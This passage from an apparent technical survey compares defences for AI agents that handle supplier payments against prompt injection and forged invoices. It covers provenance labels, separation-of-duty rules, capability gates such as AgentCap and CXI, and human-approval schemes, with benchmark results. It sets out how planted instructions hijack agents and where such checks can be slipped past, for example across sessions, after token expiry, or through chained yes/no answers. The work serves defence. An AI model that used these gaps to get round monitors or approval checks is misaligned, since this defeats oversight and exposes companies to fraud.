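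| Object-based | Nobody reviews homework that they submitted, but they may review other people's | Nobody approves a payment to an account that they entered |
| Operational | In a role-playing project, one student can't perform all the roles that a task requires | Nobody performs every step of a payment |
| History-based | Combines the previous two and can set an order, such as review after submission and before grading | Approval must follow the last change to the account |
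| Weighted | An assistant may grade once the reviews add up to 3, where a student's review counts 1 and a designated grader's counts 2 | Larger payments need more approvals |

The object-based rule catches Bob when he performs both steps. The policy follows one path from the account number to the edit that produced it and then to the acting user, and another from the approval to the approver. If both paths end at Bob, the policy denies the payment. A path can run through earlier versions of an object, so Bob's edit still counts if Alice later corrects the supplier's postcode and saves the record again.

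Nguyen and colleagues built a prototype on XACML, an older policy standard, and timed it on simulated data. When the links formed a single chain, a decision took 0.017 seconds for 2,000 links and 0.718 seconds for 12,000. When the links branched out from one object, the times were 0.014 and 0.069 seconds. A supplier's record will rarely have thousands of versions, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

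A bigger difficulty is that Nguyen and colleagues' model assumes the system captures every relevant transaction. They leave the method of capture to other research, and a language model makes capture harder. If the agent writes the account number after reading fifty emails, a cautious approach has to link the number to all fifty in the graph.

### Comparing the writers of two values

An integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a value can support a similar rule without a search through a graph. Let W(v) be the writers of value v. The policy requires that

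W(payee account) ∩ W(approval) = ∅

so the account number and the approval must have no writer in common. This rule and the cases below are a constructed illustration. The approver presses a button in the payment system, so no model writes the approval.

| Case | W(payee account) | W(approval) | In common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice phones Norden Paper and enters the new number; Carol approves | {Alice} | {Carol} | Nobody | Allow |
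| Bob changes the account and approves | {Bob} | {Bob} | Bob | Deny |
| Bob emails the number to Alice, and her agent enters it; Bob approves | {Alice, Bob} | {Bob} | Bob | Deny |
| Alice types the number, but her agent reads the whole finance team's emails before entering it; Carol approves | {Alice, Bob, Carol, and the rest of the team} | {Carol} | Carol | Deny, wrongly |

Both identity checks missed the third case. The fourth is a false denial caused by label creep. Carol may only have emailed Alice about the holiday rota, but the conservative rule treats everyone whose message is in the agent's context as a possible writer of the number, so nobody on the team could approve the payment. If the mailbox also contains outside mail, the list of possible writers includes "anyone who can email the company", which covers every employee.

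Hidden variables like those in FIDES would avoid this false denial, because the number from Alice's request would keep the label {Alice}. Alice could also enter the number in an ordinary form, with no model in between.

Extra names on a list can cause a false denial but never a false approval, because if W ⊆ W′ and W′ has no names in common with the approval, then neither does W. A missing name is more dangerous because it can hide an overlap and cause a false approval. In the extreme case, a value with no label has an empty list, which overlaps with nothing, so the policy must also deny the payment when either list is empty.

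The conflict rule doesn't replace a limit on who may set bank details. Suppose the mail server authenticates the fraudster's domain, so the label narrows the possible writers to people at that domain. Carol isn't one of them, so the lists don't overlap and the conflict rule allows the payment. The company also needs to require that

W(payee account) ⊆ {people allowed to set bank details}

Carol may have checked the number only against the fraudster's PDF. To catch this, the payment system could add the writers of any evidence she opened before approving to the approval's list, and the fraudster would then appear on both lists. The system would have to exclude the account number itself from that evidence, since otherwise the lists would always overlap. It also couldn't record what Carol read on a printout.

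### Identity data behind the writer lists

The rule works only if every system identifies Bob as the same person. The mail server has his address, the supplier database has his login, and the agent platform may have only a service account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which the service behind a tool receives the agent's identity but not the scope of authority that the agent's human sponsor delegated. Such a supplier database might record only that `ap-agent` changed the account, with no link to Bob.

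For each change to a field, the database should store the person for whom the agent acted and the writers on the new value's label. If Bob emails Alice a phone number and her agent enters it, Bob's name appears only on the label. The database should store this for each field because Bob may have changed only the phone number.

The label has to name the people who actually contributed to the record, because a list of everyone with permission to edit it is too broad. With such a list, Bob would appear as a possible writer of every supplier's account, so he could never approve a payment, even to a supplier whose record he had never opened. Shared logins cause a similar problem, because the label must include everyone who has the password.

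PACT, the monitor by Fan and colleagues, already keeps a list of each value's sources, but it labels every user instruction USER, so its labels would not distinguish Alice from Bob. It would need to record which person gave the instruction as well as the type of source.

### AgentCap's seven conditions

AgentCap, a system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, combines a source check with rules about what an agent may do in one session. The agent has no standing permission to use its tools. For each proposed call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a capability, in this case a signed token. It checks seven conditions in order and issues the token only if all of them hold:

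1. The agent isn't sandboxed, a state in which it has lost all its authority.
2. The tool corresponds to an entry in the policy's catalog.
3. The protected arguments have acceptable provenance.
4. The policy permits the agent's declared intent, such as `pay_bill`, for this entry.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite in the same session.
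7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with authority already held in that session.

The token specifies the agent, action, resource, intent and session, as well as how long it lasts and how many calls it covers. A separate gateway verifies it before the tool runs. In the published banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must first hold a token for `get_balance` and have a trust score of at least 0.8. The policy protects only the recipient argument.

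None of the token's listed fields holds the account number. The gateway checks that the action and resource match, but the tool receives the number that passed the source check only if the wrapper around the tools passes it on unchanged. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that attackers can't compromise this wrapper.

The fourth condition only stops the agent from using a token for a purpose unrelated to the one it was issued for. Meeting it is not evidence of good behaviour, because the model supplies the declared intent.

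The trust score could cause trouble in practice. It starts at 0.8 by default, and each denied or anomalous call multiplies it by 0.7. A normal outcome closes only 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. After a single denial, the score is 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to the 0.8 that `send_money` requires. Three denials in a row would bring the score to 0.274, below the 0.3 limit at which the policy sandboxes the agent.

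With these settings, a fraudster could stop an agent's payments by planting an instruction that leads to three forbidden calls. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, which sandboxed the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies. The legitimate request in each trial still went through, but a company would need to test this with its own payment rules.

### Forbidden combinations of authority

The seventh condition is the closest to separation of duty. A policy might forbid any session from having authority both to read sensitive data and to send messages outside the company. In the invoice example, it could forbid any session from having authority both to edit supplier records and to pay suppliers.

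Separation-of-duty rules can conflict with the list of prerequisites. A pre-deployment policy analyzer found that an agent could never obtain `delete_customer` in a customer-service policy, because one rule required a combination that another prohibited. That policy had eight kinds of authority and banned 6 of the 28 possible pairs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in the banking policy. The corrected policy banned 9 of 55 pairs, and the analyzer found that agents could still complete all six declared workflows.

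The check resembles the simple rule from the homework example. It covers only one session, and the token identifies an agent but not a person, so Bob could change the account in one session and approve the payment in another. If expired tokens no longer count as held, an agent could change the account, wait 30 seconds and then pay in the same session.

The rule can also be too strict. It bans pairs of authority even when they concern different suppliers, so an agent that had just corrected one supplier's address couldn't pay another supplier. The object-based rule would allow that payment.

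### A value that appears in both kinds of source

For the third condition, the policy author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and selected fields in the company's systems. AgentCap records the values each source provides and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted content supports its value.

Let S(v) be the set of sources that contain the value v, and let T be the set of trusted sources. AgentCap accepts the value if

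S(v) ∩ T ≠ ∅

so one trusted source is enough. If the policy instead joined the labels of all the sources that contain the value, it would accept the value only if S(v) ⊆ T, which means every one of them must be trusted.

The difference matters when a value appears in both kinds of source. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay two suppliers, Norden Paper and Baltic Print, and the agent has looked up both in the company's records. Baltic Print sends a forged Norden Paper invoice that gives Baltic Print's account number.

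| Account number for the Norden Paper payment | In a trusted source | In the PDF | AgentCap's check | Join of all matching sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by the clerk and absent from the PDF | Yes | No | Accept | Trusted |
| Typed by the clerk and printed on the genuine invoice | Yes | Yes | Accept | Untrusted |
| A stranger's account, found only in the PDF | No | Yes | Reject | Untrusted |
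| Baltic Print's account, on file and in the forged PDF | Yes | Yes | Accept | Untrusted |

AgentCap's rule is better for the genuine invoice, since a number the clerk typed shouldn't become suspect just because the supplier also printed it. But the check can't distinguish that case from the last row, where the number is a genuine entry in the company's records but the forged PDF is the only reason to use it for Norden Paper.

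The writer rule wouldn't necessarily help. If Alice entered Baltic Print's account number long ago and Carol approves the payment, nobody is on both lists. The policy should require the account number to come from the record of the supplier being paid. This attack is fairly narrow, because the attacker needs an account that already appears in a trusted source.

### AgentCap's results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

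Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the 949 attack cases in the current version of AgentDojo and the 1,054 in InjecAgent. The table shows each result first without AgentCap, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Utility under attack | Loss of utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
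| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

On AgentDojo, the losses in the last column correspond to three and seven of the 97 user tasks. InjecAgent has no attack-free cases, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built 51 from its user tasks. AgentCap lost the equivalent of two of these with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5.4.

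The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o show where the policies had gaps. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, such as the amount in the banking policy, or a protected value from an unlabelled field. If the same policies applied to both models, the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.4 must be partly due to the model itself, which resisted the attacks that worked on GPT-4o.

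People wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the benchmark's user tasks, and froze them before the tests. The policies contain no rules aimed at particular attack texts. However, their writers knew the user tasks in advance, and a company won't have a complete list of its clerks' future requests when it writes its policy. The InjecAgent policy relied even more on knowledge of the test, since it used the benchmark's record of which tool each user task legitimately needs.

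This also makes the comparison with Progent somewhat uneven. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent allowed about as many attacks as AgentCap, but when there was no attack, it completed 68.04 percent of tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35 percent. Progent's model-written policies often failed to cover legitimate values and so blocked them. Some of AgentCap's lead is therefore probably due to the work that went into its policies.

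Each result comes from a single run, so the small rise in GPT-4o's utility under attack may be due to chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't test AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it, and they leave that for future work. Every check they timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is not a concern.

### Labels and records of past actions

Labels can answer some questions about the payment, while others need a record of what people and agents have done.

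| Question | What the policy needs |
|---|---|
| Did anyone without permission contribute to the account number? | The number's label |
| Did one person contribute to both the number and the approval? | Both values' labels |
| Did Carol approve after the last change to the account? | The order of the two events |
| Did two different people approve? | A record of each approval |
| Has the company already paid this invoice? | A record of past payments |

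The writer rule can fail because it does not account for the order of events. Suppose Carol approves the payment on Monday, and Bob changes the account on Tuesday. The lists are {Bob} and {Carol}, so the rule allows a payment to an account that Carol never approved. A history-based rule would require a new approval after the change. The payment system could also store the account number in the approval and deny payment to any other account.

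A rule can't reliably count approvals from labels either, because a join keeps the names but not what each person did. The label {Carol, Dan} might mean that both approved the payment, or that Carol approved a note Dan wrote.

The boundary is less sharp when labels accumulate over time. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) applies the kind of ordered labels used in information-flow control to Brewer and Nash's policy. Sandhu's lecture slides, *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, state that the policy "requires some kind of dynamic labelling". An agent's context label is dynamic in this sense. If labels listed companies, an agent that had read files on Oil Company A and Bank A would have the context label {Oil Company A, Bank A}, which is the history that Brewer and Nash's rule needs.

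But a context label usually lasts only as long as the conversation. An analyst who opened a new conversation would start with an empty list, so the label would have to persist for the analyst across conversations and agents.

The policy would also need more than a limit on the label. Suppose a limit π accepts an analyst who has read about either oil company, so {Oil Company A} ⊑ π and {Oil Company B} ⊑ π. By the definition of a join,

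{Oil Company A} ⊔ {Oil Company B} ⊑ π

so the limit also accepts an analyst who has read about both. "Either but not both" therefore needs a list of forbidden combinations. Limits on writers fail in the same way for Bob: if he may enter account numbers and may approve payments, both values pass their own limits even when he wrote both.

Costa and colleagues point out that an agent's program could easily keep the sequence of executed actions with the labels and check policies that use both. *AGATE* (2026) describes a gate that combines the source of data with a record of which authority the agent has already used and which effects it has repeated. Such a record could catch a second payment of the same invoice, even if every argument had the same label as before.

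Such a record covers only the actions the monitor observes. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes this limit for VIGIL, which checks the order of events and the flow of values between tool calls. If Bob changes Norden Paper's account on the supplier database's own web page, an agent's monitor has no record of the edit. The policy decision point would have to get the name of the last editor from the database.

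## Releasing a blocked value by validation or endorsement

Suppose Norden Paper really has changed banks, and the only copy of its new account number is on the invoice it emailed. The number is untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. That is the right decision on the evidence, because a forged invoice would have the same labels. But the company still owes Norden the money, so it needs a way to get the number approved.

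Endorsement deliberately changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted. Like declassification, it is an exception to the rule that labels only get stricter, so it is only as safe as the mechanism that grants it, which may be a limit on the value's form, a check by trusted code, or a person's approval.

### Answers limited to a type

FIDES can add a type to each label. When the planning model sends a question to the quarantined model, it can specify the form of the answer, and the software that runs the quarantined model prevents it from generating anything else. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

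bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A label is then a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is a security label and μ is a type. A yes/no answer drawn from the PDF has the label (untrusted, bool). A policy can accept a value with that label for a consequential action and still reject one labelled (untrusted, string).

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. For the invoice, this gives:

| Answer drawn from the PDF | Possible values | Information | What the PDF's author can choose |
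|---|---|---|---|
| Is the invoice overdue? | 2 | 1 bit | Which of two branches the agent takes |
| One of three actions | 3 | 1.6 bits | The action |
| One of 500 suppliers on file | 500 | 9.0 bits | Which supplier gets the money |
| An amount up to 10,000 euros, in cents | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | The amount |
| A German account number | At most 10¹⁸ | 59.8 bits | Any account in Germany |
| Free text | No limit | No limit | Anything, including an instruction |

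The account number has 22 characters, but the country code is fixed and the two check digits follow from the rest, which leaves 18 free digits.

A single bit can be enough to steer the planning model into a harmful branch, as Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. Costa and colleagues argue that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection, which is true of planted instructions, because they need words. But suppose the clerk has told the agent to pay overdue invoices at once and send all others to a manager. The fraudster prints "overdue" on the invoice, the quarantined model correctly answers yes, and the payment skips the manager. The number of bits doesn't measure the possible damage, which depends on what the branches do.

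Small answers can also combine to convey a larger value. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a context with sixty yes/no answers, enough to encode a German account number, has the same type label as a context with one. A policy meant to limit a stranger's influence would have to count the answers as well as check their type. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar problem with secrets in CaMeL's interpreter, where a program can leak one bit and repeat the leak any number of times.

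In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents in which a quarantined model can pass the planning model only restricted types: integers, decimal numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list. The shopping agent never shows product reviews to its planning model. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on its relevance, and the planning model receives the median of each score. The other two agents schedule meetings and fix software bugs. They report that attack success dropped to zero for all three agents.

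They do not cover attacks that use false but well-formed data. A fake review can praise a bad product without containing any instruction, and the median protects against one such review but not against a hundred. In the invoice example, the digits of the fraudster's account number form an integer, so this rule would let the number through to the planning model.

Costa and colleagues left restricted types out of the FIDES evaluation because they judged them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The evaluation therefore does not show how many of the data-dependent tasks (7 of the 16 in banking and 9 of the 21 in Slack) restricted types would recover, or how often an attacker could exploit them.

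### Checking a value against an independent source

A check on the value itself can stop a substitution that a type limit would miss. Seip and colleagues built one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It has two steps:

1. A component that never receives the untrusted value works out what the value should be, using only trusted sources. The result can be a single value, a finite set or a pattern.
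2. Ordinary code compares the untrusted value with that expectation. If they match, the value becomes trusted.

In their example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Asking a second model whether this is the right package would be unsafe, because an attacker could choose a name that includes text meant to persuade that model. Under the two-step check, the planning model could instead list suitable packages from its own knowledge before it learns what the post recommends.

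An attacker can make the check fail but can't get it to accept a value outside E, the set of values that match the expectation. The attacker can still choose any member of E, which amounts to log₂ |E| bits of influence. For example, a pattern that accepts every well-formed account number would accept the attacker's. If E has only one member, the attacker has no choice, but the agent could then use that value directly and ignore the document. The method is most useful when trusted sources narrow the options but leave more than one.

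On one set of tasks that mixed web pages and desktop programs, the system completed 86.2 percent with the model Qwen3.8-27B, while a version of CaMeL for computer use completed 18.5 percent. No attacks succeeded against the new system. Seip and colleagues assume that the user has listed trusted websites and contacts, and that no attacker has compromised any of them.

Norden Paper's new number would fail this check because the vendor-master record still holds the old one. The check should reject it, since the company has no independent evidence for the new number yet.

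### CXI's release for a single argument

A release can also be too broad. If the agent needs the invoice number from the PDF, endorsing that text for every purpose would let it turn up later as a payee or a command. CXI, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes, limits each release to one argument of one tool:

1. A model proposes a value from the untrusted text. The value stays untrusted.
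2. Trusted code converts it to a standard form and validates it against trusted data, for example by checking that a file path lies inside the repository.
3. The code issues a typed release, which records the value's type and source and names the single argument it may fill.

A path taken from an error log can then fill `file_path`, but it can't be used to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. For the payment, a release could let "NP-2291" fill only the reference. The account number is harder to release safely, because a validator that tested only its format and check digits would pass the fraudster's number, which belongs to a real account.

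CXI tracks everything that may have influenced an argument, even if the characters themselves came from a trusted source. Let Π(f) be the set of influences on the protected argument f. The gate in front of the tool accepts the value v if

- every influence in Π(f) may affect f, and
- at least one influence in Π(f) authorizes v.

CXI would therefore reject Baltic Print's account number for the Norden Paper payment if the forged PDF was the reason for choosing it, whereas AgentCap would accept it.

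To keep untrusted text out of Π(f), CXI has a model generate each protected argument separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted data and any releases that are valid for that argument. With open models, the software can also block the model's attention to untrusted text. With models behind a vendor's interface, CXI can control what it sends but can't verify how the model processes it.

### Exact effects and authority to make the call

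Some arguments have to depend on untrusted text and are also dangerous in themselves. For example, the code that fixes a bug depends on the bug report, and a database query may depend on a supplier's email. A type limited to short values can't hold that code or query, and labeling it trusted would give little information about what it does when it runs.

CXI therefore authorizes the effect. For an SQL database query, trusted code parses the statement and works out what it would change, given the database's structure and the user's role. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to correct Norden Paper's postcode. A query that changes only that field in that record can pass. If a planted instruction makes the query change the account number too, the authorization no longer covers its effect. For a code change, the authorization covers the starting version, the file paths, and the old and new contents,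 so applying the same change to another version needs a new authorization. Shell commands run only in a form that trusted code has produced, with limits on files, network access and processes.

Releasing a blocked value is separate from authorizing the call itself. CXI issues a capability for one action, with limits such as an expiry time, a budget and a number of retries. A ledger marks the capability as spent before the tool runs. A planted instruction to "send the payment again", which PACT does not cover, would fail because the agent would have no capability for a second payment. In ten fault tests with 29 attempts to spend a capability, the ledger admitted no duplicates. Preventing a duplicate outside the agent also requires the payment service to detect a repeated request.

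The gate ties the arguments, the effect and the capability to a digest of the same proposed action. If anything changes after validation, the digest changes and the call fails.

### CXI's results and their cost

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes with 1,739 model calls. The agents safely completed 199 episodes, or 28 percent. This figure pools six test conditions, so it doesn't measure CXI's own utility. In the conditions with exact-effect authorization, the gate admitted 204 calls, and none had an unauthorized argument, effect or invocation.

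The 400 repository episodes give a clearer view of the cost:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 231 | 57.8% |
| The program couldn't parse the model's output | 73 | 18.3% |
| The proposed effect received no authorization | 61 | 15.3% |
| The change ran but didn't complete the task | 35 | 8.8% |

The 61 refusals are the closest thing to a direct downside of authorization, although some may have been justified. Parsing failures may partly reflect the strict output format. No unauthorized action ran in these episodes either.

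The absence of such "escapes" means that the gate enforced its policy, but admitted actions could still have been harmful, because a bad value that a lax validator approved would not count as an escape. In one adversarial test, models gave the gate an unauthorized argument to block in 196 of 300 cases.

A separate test ran 20 attacks against CXI and against partial versions of the same checks. A check modelled on argument-level provenance rejected 12, and one with releases for single arguments but no ledger rejected 10. CXI rejected all 20 and allowed the six legitimate cases. The attacks were designed to test CXI's mechanisms, so the results show that the mechanisms serve different purposes but don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

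The remaining burden is writing the policies. The evaluated set covered 24 kinds of action and 149 arguments. A first audit found 18 faults, nine of them serious, including payloads that nobody had classified as having effects and releases with no fixed destination. An accounts department that wrote its own validators would probably make similar mistakes.

### Endorsing data once or approving each call

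When no trusted source can confirm a value, the agent can ask a person. Prudentia, the planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user to endorse the contents of a hidden variable before it reads them, which leaves the context trusted. It can also read the contents without endorsement, which taints the context, and then ask the user to approve each later call that the policy blocks.

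One example is an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can work through the list alone after that one decision. Without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. If the agent only needs to read the email and report back, it should ask for neither endorsement nor approval, since no consequential call will follow.

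The agent therefore has to plan ahead. Prudentia's tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and the agent tracks its context label. Before it reads a hidden variable, it is supposed to call a `plan` tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make. The model chooses which kind of request to make, but fixed policy checks determine when a call needs human approval, so an attacker can't remove that requirement by manipulating the model.

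Endorsement saves effort because one decision can cover many values. If the seventh item on the list is "pay Norden Paper at its new account", endorsing the email also releases the new account number. A request to approve the payment would at least have shown that number next to the payee. For the invoice, it would be safer to endorse only the account number, after the quarantined model has extracted it.

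Kolluri and colleagues left out a matching request to declassify data. They prefer that the user approve the specific call, because whether a secret should be shared depends on who will receive it and why.

### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defences. In those comparisons, the protected agent got no human help and the unprotected agent needed no approval for its actions, although products often require approval for consequential calls. Two new measures count human interventions. Let vᵢ be the number of interventions that task i requires, and n the number of tasks.

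HITL load = sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without help.

The table gives TCR@0 and then the HITL load for one run of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Approval for every consequential call | FIDES | Prudentia |
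|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 59.4 | 50.3% / 7.8 | 42.5% / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% / 48.2 | 50.1% / 18.8 | 59.1% / 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% / 48.6 | 53.2% / 36.8 | 59.4% / 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% / 52.0 | 57.1% / 41.3 | 72.7% / 7.3 |

Prudentia did better than FIDES on both measures with the three reasoning models and worse on both with GPT-4o. Planning around a policy seems to need a fairly capable model. With GPT-5, allowing one intervention per task raised Prudentia's completion rate from 72.7 to 79.5 percent, and allowing unlimited interventions raised it only to 80.0 percent.

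The load ignores failures, so it can mislead when agents complete different numbers of tasks. An agent that completed nothing would have a load of zero. The policies, which came from the FIDES tests, also ignored the labels of a payment's arguments, so some payments may count as needing no help even though the account number came from an untrusted file. A company that protected that argument would have to involve people more often.

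Planning also costs money. An average banking task run on GPT-4o cost about 3.9 US cents with Prudentia, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 0.4 cents with the basic planner and label checks. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

Prudentia stopped every attack on WASP without human help. An ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. With o3-mini, both agents completed 72.9 percent of the GitLab tasks, but Prudentia completed 58.3 percent of the Reddit tasks and the ordinary agent completed 25.0 percent. The ordinary agent was often distracted by planted instructions that Prudentia kept hidden. None of the WASP tasks called for endorsement, so these results don't test it.

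### Approval fatigue

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia without human participants, assuming that a person would approve the calls in a successful run and stop any call that came from an attack. Whenever the agent asks for help, their security result depends on the person stopping the attack, which studies of real users give good reason to doubt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, only 143 of them (13.6 percent) blocked it. About 17 percent blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

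The testers worked in a prepared environment where their own files weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, since it now lets an automatic classifier replace most of these prompts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This gives some support to Prudentia's approach of asking for one larger decision instead of ten small ones. But users may reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice an instruction planted in an email.

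Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that sending more actions to a reviewer can make oversight worse, though it did not test this on people.

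Most fixes in use reduce prompts by trusting more actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, products either let users approve a whole class of actions in advance or rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. It wouldn't help with the payment, because a sandbox can't contain the loss once money is sent to a fraudster.

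### Provenance in the approval prompt

Labels could also improve the prompts that remain. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals, but a planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The final request, to send `report.csv` to the approved auditor, looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file was made from.

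Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the data's history linked to the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

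Giving volunteers more information helped considerably but doubled the time they took per decision. The benefit of linking the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

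Even with the best prompt, reviewers let almost a quarter of the unsafe requests through. Half of the requests were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions, so the study doesn't measure how a clerk would do after hundreds of genuine invoices. The prompt also depends on the monitor that supplies the history, which detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

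*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that a compromised agent could deceive many of them. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding friction, monitoring the quality of approvals and changing roles so that people have no incentive to approve by default.

For a new bank account, the company could require a check that a tired clerk can't pass by clicking "approve" out of habit. The clerk would phone Norden Paper on the number already on file and, without seeing the account number in the PDF, type in the one the supplier reads out. Ordinary code would then compare the two account numbers. Seip and colleagues automate the same check, and here the phone call is the independent source.

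The program should also keep the value's original sources after the endorsement and add the endorser's name. If the new label were only "trusted", Bob could email his own account number to the agent, endorse it and approve the payment, and the separation-of-duty rule would not block him because the label would not include his name.

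## Passing labels between agents, tool servers and policy engines

The policy decision point can require a trusted account number only if it receives the number's label. In the invoice example, one program fetches the email, another runs the planning model, a third holds the supplier records and a fourth evaluates the policy. These programs may come from several vendors. If any of them drops the label, the policy decision point has only the account number's digits to evaluate.

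### Labels in MCP messages

In June 2026, Microsoft published a format for sending labels through the Model Context Protocol. It uses `_meta`, a field the protocol reserves for additional metadata from clients and servers. Both tool calls and tool results can carry labels there. Clients and servers that don't support labels can ignore the field and keep working.

Each label has a key in JSONPath, a standard notation for addressing parts of a JSON document. The key `$` stands for the whole request, and `$.arguments.account` for the argument named `account`. In this format, the honest payment to Norden Paper could look like this:

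```
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Norden Paper",
    "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
    "amount": 8200,
    "reference": "NP-2291"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "trusted", "confidentiality": "private" },
      "$.arguments.reference":
           { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "private" }
    }
  }
}
```

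A label applies to everything nested inside the part it names, so the tool name, payee, account number and amount are trusted. Only the reference has a different label, because it came from the PDF. If the account number had also come from the PDF, the client would add an entry marking `$.arguments.account` as untrusted.

Labels also pass upwards to enclosing parts that have no label of their own. Here `$.arguments` has none, so it inherits "trusted" from the request and "untrusted" from the reference. Microsoft's description doesn't specify how to combine the two labels, but their join, "untrusted", is the safe choice.

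An explicit label on an enclosing part overrides the labels from the parts inside it, so a policy author can miss a stricter label. In Microsoft's example of a message to a Teams channel, the whole request is labeled untrusted and public, but the message text is labeled trusted and readable by only two people. A policy that looked up the confidentiality of `$`, the whole request, would get "public" and could release the text to the entire channel. Microsoft's sample policy avoids this by looking up the readers of the message text.

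Each message has to include its labels because a server can't rely on the protocol to link one call to the next. GitHub (2026) announced that the protocol would remove sessions and become stateless on 28 July 2026.

### Who writes, carries and reads the labels

| Component | Its job | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Labels its results, taking account of the labels on the arguments | A stranger's text may count as trusted |
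| Gateway | Labels results for servers that don't | The same, for every server behind it |
| Client, the program around the model | Keeps labels with the data and attaches them to the next call | Any label may disappear |
| Policy engine | Reads the labels and returns allow, deny or ask | A forbidden call may go through |

The company has to trust all four. It doesn't have to trust the planning model, as long as the client writes `_meta` from its own records and not from the model's output, which an attacker can manipulate. The client should also ignore anything in the body of an email that looks like a label.

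Microsoft's format also lets a server publish a policy for each of its tools. This is convenient because the server's developers know what the tools do, but a malicious server could publish a policy that allows every call. The company should therefore accept policies only from servers it trusts and add its own rules for things like supplier accounts.

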